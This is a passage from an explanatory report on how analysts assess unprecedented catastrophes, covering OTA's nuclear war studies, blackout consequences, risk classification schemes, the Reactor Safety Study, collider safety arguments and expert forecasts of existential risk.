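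| Missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | Less than 1 to 11 percent of Americans, or less than 1 to 5 percent of Soviet citizens |
| Military and economic targets, using much of the attacker's arsenal | 35 to 77 percent of Americans (70 to 160 million), or 20 to 40 percent of Soviet citizens |

OTA designed the refinery attack itself. For the two largest attacks, it compared calculations that government agencies had already made, which covered only the first 30 days. The agencies' figures vary so much mainly because the agencies assumed different things about where people would be and how well people would shelter from fallout. OTA's own figures were just as sensitive to such assumptions. Its estimate of American deaths in the refinery attack fell by a third if the weapons exploded at ground level and everyone used the best shelter within two miles. Its estimate of Soviet deaths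 was about 800,000 if the people near the refineries lived in apartment blocks and 1.5 million if they lived in houses, and OTA had no data on which was true.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was unusually frank about what it could not calculate. Some effects, such as fires and a shortage of medical care, were certain to occur, but nobody could say how large they would be. For others, such as political disintegration or irreversible ecological change, neither the likelihood nor the size could be calculated. OTA considered both kinds at least as important as the effects it could calculate. It described them in words and commissioned a piece of fiction about life in Charlottesville, Virginia, after a war. It also explained that survivors would have to restart production before their remaining stocks ran out. If they failed, each year would be poorer than the one before. OTA did not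 predict whether they would succeed.

Later research supports this caution. In 1983, a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool much of the planet, an effect now known as nuclear winter. Scientists still disagree about how severe it would be. OTA did not predict nuclear winter, and its death tolls did not account for fires or lasting ecological damage. But it had listed fires among the effects it could not measure and had declined to rule out the ecological damage.

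About four years before the 1979 study, the same committee had asked OTA to check testimony in which Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave surprisingly low estimates of deaths in a limited nuclear war. Physics Today reported that OTA found some of the Pentagon's assumptions unreasonable. In its letter requesting the 1979 study, an appendix to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the committee credited the earlier work with "substantially improved analyses" by the Defense Department. The 1979 study's effect on SALT II is harder to judge, because the Senate never voted on the treaty.

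After the Cold War, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) returned to weapons of this kind in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), which begins by observing that such weapons let small nations, and even groups within nations, kill on a scale that few countries could otherwise manage. Besides assessing the risks, OTA gave Congress the background to non-proliferation policy and weighed the benefits and drawbacks of on-site inspections, in which foreign inspectors visit a country's facilities to check that it is complying with a treaty. The United States had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which relies on such inspections, in January 1993, and the Senate still had to approve it. Senators could consider whether inspectors were likely to detect cheating without first estimating the chance of an attack.

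### A long power failure

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Physical Vulnerability of Electric Systems to Natural Disasters and Sabotage* (1990) examined whether disasters or sabotage could cause long power cuts in the United States. The German parliament's assessment office later studied what such a power cut would do to society. Thomas Petermann and colleagues at the Karlsruhe institute completed the study in 2010 and published it as a book in 2011. *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, an online essay about the book, calls it the most comprehensive analysis of the subject that the essay's author had found.

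Petermann and colleagues assumed a blackout that lasted at least two weeks and covered several German states, and they traced its effects through one sector after another. Telephone and internet services fail early, which makes it hard for the authorities to organize help or tell people what is happening. Electric trains stop at once, and road traffic dwindles as fuel runs short. Water systems stop working, although emergency wells can supply a little water. Shops run out of food because suppliers cannot refrigerate or deliver it. Hospitals are in serious trouble within days, and after a week most critical care is impossible.

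Much of the damage comes from connections between sectors. A hospital with a diesel generator soon needs more diesel, so someone has to contact a driver when the telephones are down and pump fuel from a depot that has no electricity. An assessor who studied only hospitals could easily miss this dependence and conclude that they would cope.

The researchers accepted that such a blackout might be improbable, but thought it would be a national catastrophe. The power failure in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 partly supported their account of a blackout's early effects, since trains stopped and many people lost their phone connections within hours. Most customers had power again by the next morning, so the outage did not show what would happen after a week.

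Leaving out the probability has advantages. Politicians who disagree about how likely a blackout is can still agree about which back-ups would fail, and a very rough estimate of the chances is sometimes enough for a planner. Suppose that spare transformers costing €100 million would reduce the losses from a long blackout by €50 billion. They are worth buying if the chance of such a blackout during their lifetime is more than 0.2 percent (100 million ÷ 50 billion). The committee needs only a reason to think the chance is above or below 0.2 percent.

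This doesn't work if credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. A government also cannot use a study of consequences to decide whether to spend its next €100 million on blackouts or pandemics. And the answer depends on how bad a disaster the assessor assumed. If the assessor had assumed a two-day blackout, the transformers would have looked like a waste of money.

### Klinke and Renn's risk classes

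Ortwin Renn complained in 1982 that a figure for expected damage can hide a small chance of disaster. In the 1990s he and Andreas Klinke, at the Center of Technology Assessment in Stuttgart, developed an alternative and set it out in *Prometheus unbound* (1999). They judge a risk by its probability and possible damage, but also by how uncertain both estimates are, how far the harm spreads, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and how long it takes to appear. The final criterion is how much public anger or protest the risk could cause.

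Klinke and Renn used these criteria to sort risks into six classes named after figures from Greek legend. One is named after Damocles, who had to eat dinner under a sword that hung by a single hair. Another is named after the Cyclops, who had only one eye, because analysts can estimate the damage from these risks but not their probability.

| Class | Possible damage | Probability | Example | Treatment |
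|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very large | Low and fairly well known | Nuclear reactors, large dams | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Large and fairly well known | Uncertain | Earthquakes | Risk-based, with precautions |
| Pythia | Uncertain, perhaps very large | Uncertain | A self-reinforcing greenhouse effect | Precautionary |
| Pandora's box | Uncertain, but widespread and lasting | Uncertain | Long-lived chemical pollutants | Precautionary |
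| Cassandra | Large, but long delayed | High | Gradual climate change | Discursive |
| Medusa | Small | Low | Radiation from mobile phone masts | Discursive |

Under a risk-based treatment, regulators rely on estimates of damage and probability. For Damocles risks, they would mainly try to limit the worst possible accident, for example by keeping a chemical plant's stocks small. A precautionary treatment is for risks whose estimates are too uncertain to rely on. Regulators might allow a technology only in a small area, where they could contain a mistake, and pay for research into substitutes. A discursive treatment relies on public discussion, because people tend to ignore the distant dangers in the Cassandra class and to fear those in the Medusa class more than the evidence justifies. *A new and better way of classifying and managing risks?*, a commentary on the scheme, puts the Cyclops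 class under risk-based management but considers precautionary measures more appropriate, because the probabilities in that class are poorly defined.

A technology with a small chance of an enormous disaster therefore belongs in the Damocles class only if analysts have good reason to trust the probability. If they know how bad the disaster would be but not how likely it is, the technology belongs in the Cyclops class, and if they know neither, it belongs in the Pythia class. Most technologies that nobody has used will start in the Pythia class. Renn's *Emerging Risks* describes newly emerging risks similarly, as risks where we don't know how likely or how large the harms and benefits would be.

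The scheme usefully treats ignorance about a probability as a reason for caution, where a regulator might otherwise round the probability down to zero. But somebody still has to decide how well the probability is known, and may have an interest in the answer. A company would prefer its product to be in the Damocles class, where a low calculated probability counts in its favour, than in the Pythia class, where the calculation carries little weight. The long dispute over reactor accident studies was partly about this. A risk's class can also change. In 1969 the fear that polywater would replace the world's water might have seemed to belong in the Pythia class, but a few years later it plainly belonged in the Medusa class.

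Klinke and Renn's *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (2006) extended the approach to risks whose effects spread well beyond the place or industry where they begin. The German blackout is an example. Its possible damage is large and fairly well known, but its probability is uncertain, which would put it in the Cyclops class.

### The reasonable worst case

Governments that plan for many dangers at once need a standard way to describe how bad each could be. Britain uses the "reasonable worst-case scenario", both in a confidential assessment of the most serious risks to the country and in the public version, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that the most severe risks in the latest edition are a pandemic and a failure of the water supply.

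According to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials prepared the 2023 edition by consulting experts inside and outside government to identify risks. Each department then assessed the risks it was responsible for. A flood or a cyberattack can take many forms, so the department discarded highly unlikely variations and picked the worst plausible one. It then estimated the chance of that scenario, which is lower than the chance of any flood at all. The government's *Risk assessments* show the 2023 edition's 89 risks on a grid with five levels of likelihood, from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent, and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic.

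This is a clear improvement on describing the typical outcome, and it gives planners a definite target, such as a number of hospital patients to prepare for. But discarding the highly unlikely variations leaves out the rarest and most severe outcomes. In the invented industrial process from the start of this report, with a 4.9 percent chance of a thousand deaths and a 0.1 percent chance of a million, an official would probably choose a thousand deaths as the reasonable worst case. That leaves out 1,000 of the process's 1,078 expected deaths, or about 93 percent. "Highly unlikely" also has no fixed meaning, so two departments may use different cutoffs.

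Internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) appears to let officials leave a risk off the grid if its worst case has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next one to two years, or if there is too little evidence to assess it. The risks of a new technology could easily meet both conditions. The guidance also misstates 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001 percent instead of 0.001 percent, so an official who used the percentage would keep risks up to a hundred times less likely than the fraction allows. Among the risks that are included, the grid's lowest band groups those with a 1 in 600 chance together with those with a 1 in 90,000 chance.

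Covid-19 exposed another weakness. Officials had imagined a pandemic on this scale, but assumed that only influenza could cause it. In the worst cases of the 2017 register, an influenza pandemic would kill up to 750,000 people in Britain, and an outbreak of a new infectious disease would kill about 100. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000. The inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and recommended replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios.

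New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argued in 2023 that national risk assessments should cover a longer period, include global catastrophes, and involve more experts and members of the public. A longer period would help most with assessing technologies. The UK government's 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* covered the next five years, which is long enough for most floods but too short for a technology still in the laboratory.

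Britain has some protection against dangers that its officials fail to list. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes preparing for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, whatever the cause. National stockpiles and trained response teams could be useful in a disaster that nobody predicted, though much less so if it overwhelmed every region at once.

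### RAND's assessment of six global hazards

In 2022, the US Congress passed a law ordering an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk. The assessment must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also include estimates for each of the worst threats "where reasonably feasible and credible". The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre run by RAND, the think tank where the Delphi survey originated.

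Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the published research on six hazards. For each, they asked how it could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, how good the evidence is, and what anyone could do about it. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of what they call human capability, which includes people's health and control over their own lives. They looked beyond deaths to include disasters that would kill relatively few people but bring society to a halt.

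| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions occur, but the geological record is incomplete |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1 percent | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
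| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to more than 80 percent | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents or engineered germs |
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The figures for natural hazards can be converted to the 30 years Congress asked about, giving about a 0.2 percent chance of a supervolcano eruption and about a 3 in a million chance of a 3 km asteroid or comet hitting the Earth. The estimates for nuclear war do not allow a useful calculation for that period. Willis and colleagues found that overall global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably continue to rise over the next decade. They attribute the increase to human activities, which also create the hazards whose probability is hardest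 to estimate.

Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities, although they knew some readers would expect them. There is too little evidence about several of the hazards, so they would have had low confidence in any estimate, even one from a structured survey of experts. They also thought that comparing such different hazards by a single number would "submerge more information than it would reveal". They preferred to describe how each disaster could unfold, so officials could see where to intervene and which steps were poorly understood.

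Giving no estimate is reasonable for a single hazard, but Congress had allowed an exception only for particular threats, not for the total, and nobody can calculate the total without a figure for artificial intelligence. An official with a limited budget still has to choose between hazards, and will rely on unstated assumptions about their probabilities. RAND could have published a range of expert estimates with a warning about their quality, as it did for nuclear war.

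The assessment is more informative about what happens after a disaster begins. Willis and colleagues have medium confidence in our understanding of how societies recover from catastrophes, because history offers examples. They have low confidence in our understanding of how a catastrophe could lead to extinction or the collapse of civilization. They stress that low confidence means a better understanding could easily change the conclusion, not that the probability is low.

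They also separate uncertainty that research could reduce, such as the path of an asteroid, from uncertainty that it cannot, such as the true probability of a nuclear war. (They call the reducible kind aleatory and the other kind epistemic, roughly the reverse of how most risk analysts use the terms.) They want governments to write ordinary emergency plans where the evidence is good, but recommend testing each strategy against many different scenarios if the evidence is poor.

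Congress avoided the problem by requiring, in the same law, a strategy for keeping Americans supplied with basic necessities after a catastrophe, whatever its cause. Under the U.S. Code, planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to give much help.

### Existing hazards and new technologies

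These cases are much better evidence about existing hazards than about new technologies. When OTA studied nuclear war, nuclear weapons were 34 years old and had destroyed two cities. Power grids had failed many times before the German study, though never for so long over such a wide area. British officials look only a few years ahead, so nearly everything they assess already exists. Klinke and Renn's classes can include a technology that nobody has used, but sorting risks into classes does not show what could go wrong.

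RAND is a partial exception, because it included artificial intelligence and engineered germs. Both technologies existed in 2024, but the feared catastrophes had not happened, and these were among the subjects on which RAND had the least evidence. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) similarly lists artificial intelligence among the "missing and underrepresented drivers of global risks". GAO's climate engineering study comes closer to assessing a catastrophe from a future technology, but it listed extreme events that experts had suggested, and GAO did not work out their consequences as OTA did for nuclear war.

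Assuming a disaster and tracing its effects works best when the assessor has records of something similar. The Office of Technology Assessment had decades of data on nuclear explosions, but it tried and failed to describe the effects in a large city of a small weapon that terrorists might build. Researchers could not infer enough about that case from what they knew about military weapons.

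## Can the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated?

Analysts cannot estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe by counting past cases, but the events that could combine to cause it may each have happened many times. When American engineers began estimating the chance of a nuclear meltdown in 1972, no commercial water-cooled reactor in the United States had melted its fuel. But pumps had failed and valves had stuck, and the engineers could count those failures. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into a chain of such events and combines their probabilities. If the danger comes from unknown physics or an unfamiliar technology, there may be no such events to count, and analysts have to rely on theory or expert judgement.

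### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a pipe at an imaginary chemical plant bursts once in 1,000 years. A valve should then shut off the poisonous gas, and if the valve fails, water sprays should wash the gas out of the air. Each of these barriers fails 1 time in 100. The gas reaches the neighbours only if the pipe bursts and both barriers fail, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities along that branch of the tree:

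0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

That is 1 in 10 million a year. The calculation assumes that the sprays are just as reliable when the valve has failed. If they fail 1 time in 10 once the valve has failed, the answer is ten times higher, or 1 in a million:

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes, and can show where such a dependence comes from. The valve might fail because it sticks (0.9 percent of the time) or because the plant loses electrical power (0.1 percent). Either cause is enough to make the valve fail, so the analyst joins them with an "or" gate and adds the probabilities to get 1 percent. When failures must occur together to cause the outcome, the analyst uses an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities.

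Suppose the spray pump has the same two weaknesses and runs on the same power supply. Both barriers then fail because of a power cut 1 time in 1,000, and because of separate faults only about 1 time in 12,000. Power cuts cause only a tenth of each barrier's failures, but they account for more than 90 percent of the danger to the neighbours. Engineers call the failure of both barriers from a single cause a common-cause failure.

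Multiplying small probabilities can quickly produce absurdly low estimates. One early estimate put the chance of a major reactor accident at 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 10 million billion. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Errata* to an official history, a reactor with that risk might run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted a realistic figure, so it asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study. The work took about 60 people three years and cost around $4 million. By then a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had taken over the regulation of reactors, and it published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

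Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in any year. Most meltdowns would kill few people or none, because the containment building would hold back much of the radioactivity. The team put the yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion for somebody living near a reactor. It thought its probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

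In an executive summary, the team wrote that fires, dam failures, air crashes and similar events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later deaths from cancer, because the team had no matching figures for the other hazards.

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible, had misgivings about the study, especially its summary. The commission responded in 1977 by setting up a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group reported in September 1978. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Data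 on many failures were poor, nobody knew how to quantify common causes, and some of the statistical methods were questionable. The team had also evaded some good criticisms of its draft.

Lewis's group still considered event trees and fault trees the best tool available, provided the data were adequate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the group's praise and criticism. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. This makes sense because an error that affects two designs equally cancels out in a comparison.

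Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency supply. By then, American reactors of this kind had run for a combined total of roughly 400 years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a meltdown in that time would have been only about 2 percent.

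The accident nevertheless improved the study's reputation. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen's team had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident. Regulators had focused on the sudden break of a large pipe, while the team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk.

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, and five had suffered major meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of about 1 in 2,900 per reactor per year, seven times Rasmussen's estimate and outside his team's range of error. But the study did not cover Chernobyl's design, and the three meltdowns at Fukushima had one cause, a tsunami that flooded the backup generators. Counting only Three Mile Island and Fukushima, as one accident each, gives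 a rate of about 1 in 7,000, which is within the range. Lewis's group had said that Rasmussen's team could not quantify common-cause failures like the one at Fukushima.

People can argue about how to count reactor accidents because hundreds of reactors kept running after each one and added to the safety record. A disaster that ended civilization would not leave such a record.

### Igniting the atmosphere

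Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might start an unstoppable chain reaction in the air or the oceans. They had no component failures to count, so they relied on theory. Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague examined whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to make their neighbours fuse too. They found that the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. But they mentioned a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way, and wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

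In an interview that Pearl Buck published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly said that the tests would not have gone ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not find any calculation to support this. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a key figure at Los Alamos, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe considered the analysis definitive because no bomb could plausibly create the conditions for ignition.

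Bethe was probably right about the atmosphere, but designers at the same laboratory later badly misjudged another nuclear reaction. They expected the bomb in the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. According to *Probing the Improbable*, they understood the theory but left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

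### Cosmic rays and colliders

The reviewers of the Brookhaven collider also had theory, but they could check it against evidence from nature. The feared disaster would begin with a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary atoms. Strange matter would have to be stable, strangelets with a negative charge would have to be possible, and the collider would have to produce one. The strangelet would then have to survive while it slowed down, and absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had convincing theoretical arguments against the first three conditions, but if those arguments were wrong, the last two would be plausible.

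Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, sometimes with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might break up before it did any harm, while a head-on collision between two beams could leave one nearly at rest. The reviewers had to make assumptions about this, and one group's upper limit on the risk over the collider's ten years ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions it chose.

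Besides his objection about expected deaths, Kent showed that the reviewers had misread their own numbers. In the first version of its paper, one group wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how this might have happened. On the group's most cautious assumptions, the Moon's history was equivalent to about 10,000 runs of the collider. If each run had a probability *p* of making a dangerous strangelet, the chance that the Moon would survive them all was about

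e^(−10,000*p*)

The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence that *p* is not close to 1, because its chance of surviving would then be extremely small. But if *p* is 1 in 10,000, that chance is e⁻¹, or 37 percent, so the Moon's survival is compatible with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Ruling out a risk with 95 percent confidence requires an exponent of about −3, which gives a weaker limit of 3 in 10,000.

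After Kent's criticism, the group removed the reassuring phrases and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. It also tightened its limits by a factor of ten and stressed that the theoretical arguments were sufficient on their own. But as Kent understood it, the government had already authorized the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek new approval.

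Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone planned such an experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in it. He used British rules on nuclear waste to illustrate how strict the limit might be. Those rules capped the chance of killing a handful of people at about 1 in a million per year. Killing everyone alive is about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be a billion times lower, at 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²².

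Some people involved in collider policy preferred to compare the risk with the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, which is perhaps 1 in a billion a year. They considered a smaller artificial risk acceptable. Kent replied that one danger does not justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes.

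A better objection is that Kent's limits ignore the benefits of physics, which might lead to discoveries that save many lives. Kent conceded that his limits might be too strict under some forms of cost-benefit analysis. But the reviewers had presented the risk as negligible, and had not argued that the benefits justified taking it.

Later work answered some of Kent's concerns. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument from survival. If a natural collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. They avoided this problem by considering when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their upper limit on the risk was 1 in a trillion a year. With six billion people alive, that allows 0.006 expected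 deaths a year. This is well below the single expected death that Kent would not call negligible, but the limit is still a thousand times the one he derived from the rules on nuclear waste.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that a collision might create a tiny black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this in 2008 with a series of arguments. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. A stable one would be dangerous only if it could shed its electric charge, since the Earth would long ago have trapped any charged ones made by cosmic rays without being destroyed. A stable, neutral black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or be of a kind that would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

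This is a better answer to Kent than another numerical limit, because there is danger only if all the arguments fail. But Giddings and Mangano gave no probability. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which nobody can compare with the kind of limit Kent wanted. Both colliders have since run for more than fifteen years without harm, although nobody would have survived to report a catastrophe.

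### When the safety argument may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew a general lesson from the collider debate in *Probing the Improbable*. Their formula adds in the risk that remains if a safety argument is flawed. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose the reported risk is 1 in a billion, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the risk if there is a flaw is 1 percent. The first term is about 0.000000001, and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. The total is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the reported risk. If the reported risk were 1 in a trillion instead, the total would hardly change.

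The result depends almost entirely on the last two numbers. We have at least some evidence about the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. One of the Brookhaven analyses needed around 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a chance of about 0.3 percent that at least one step is wrong.

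These comparisons are rough. Many errors do not affect the conclusion, and a prominent safety report probably gets more scrutiny than an ordinary biomedical paper. But many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

An assessor can also estimate separately how likely it is that the theory is adequate, that the model applies it properly, and that the calculations are correct. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure of the theory, 99 percent sure of the model given the theory, and 99.9 percent sure of the calculations should be about 98.8 percent sure of the whole argument. At Castle Bravo, the model was wrong. When Lord Kelvin calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, the theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

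The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and 1 percent may be far too high. A mistake in an argument for safety only takes the assessor back to what they would have believed without the argument, and is not evidence of danger. If an engineer made an error while proving that a new toaster could not destroy the world, the chance of it doing so would still be practically zero. In their example, Ord and colleagues set the risk given a flawed argument at 1 in 1,000, which brings the total risk down to about 1 in a million. The table shows the total for other choices, always with a reported risk of 1 in a billion.

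| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 900 million |

The highest total is about 90,000 times the lowest, and the lowest is barely above the reported risk. So the formula gives a good reason not to take 1 in a billion at face value, but it does not provide a reliable estimate to replace it.

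For strangelets, one could try to estimate the missing probability from the conditions for disaster. Suppose the cosmic-ray argument fails and each of the first three conditions has a 1 in 100 chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 1 in a million. But the doubts about all three come from the same physical theory, much as both barriers in the chemical plant ran on one power supply. If the first condition still had a 1 in 100 chance, but the second and third each had a 1 in 2 chance once the previous one was true, the chance of all three would be 1 in 400.

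Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must then be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the 2008 review should not be the final word. A physicist could reply that they had no substantive argument for a higher figure either. The disagreement is then about who has to provide an argument, and because the whole Earth is at stake, it seems fair to ask the people who want to run the experiment.

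A hidden flaw in an estimate of 50 percent could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but an estimate of 1 in a billion has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could also be flawed. Someone who gives it only a 10 percent chance of being right should still raise the estimate in their example from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million. People can still know some small probabilities, such as the chance of winning a lottery, which we can work out because we know exactly how the draw works.

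The best remedy is a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent when every argument against it is flawed, adding the second argument reduces the risk due to flaws from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million. Ord and his co-authors also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and appointing a "red team" to try to show that the danger is real.

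### Comparing the methods

Researchers have tried many other ways to estimate such risks. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed more than 60 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for a small research group, and usefulness for policy.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
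|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
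| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that weight some experts more | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion, such as Delphi | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal judgements, and no method does well on everything. A Bayesian network resembles a fault tree, but the analyst gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. It can therefore represent a shared power supply easily, and the analyst can update it after a near miss. But someone has to supply these probabilities, and nobody had yet used a Bayesian network to estimate an existential risk directly. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have the more basic problem that nobody can collect a winning bet on human extinction.

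Simple models can look more objective than they are. Two groups of scientists estimated the risk that laboratory research on influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance that a worker would catch the virus by the chance that biosecurity would then fail. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, according to Beard and colleagues.

A historical record with no catastrophes can mislead too. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 percent chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67 percent chance that none will hit in a century. If none does, an analyst who looks only at impacts over that century will probably underestimate the risk. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would help the analyst estimate how often one will hit.

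About 45 percent of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence. Beard and colleagues accepted opinion as a source, since there was often little else, but wanted researchers to collect it more carefully. They especially recommended structured discussion for AI, where most estimates came from simple surveys. The method of pooling the answers also matters, since their median and mean can differ by a factor of a hundred.

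### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was a large attempt at this kind of discussion. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two, and 89 experts, mostly on particular dangers such as pandemics or nuclear war. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them with others of their own type. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could debate and revise their forecasts again.

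The organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for being right, so they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. Someone who understands the evidence and the arguments on both sides should be good at this. But the bonuses can also reward a person for knowing what a mistaken crowd believes.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. Most come from the organizers' summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

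| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

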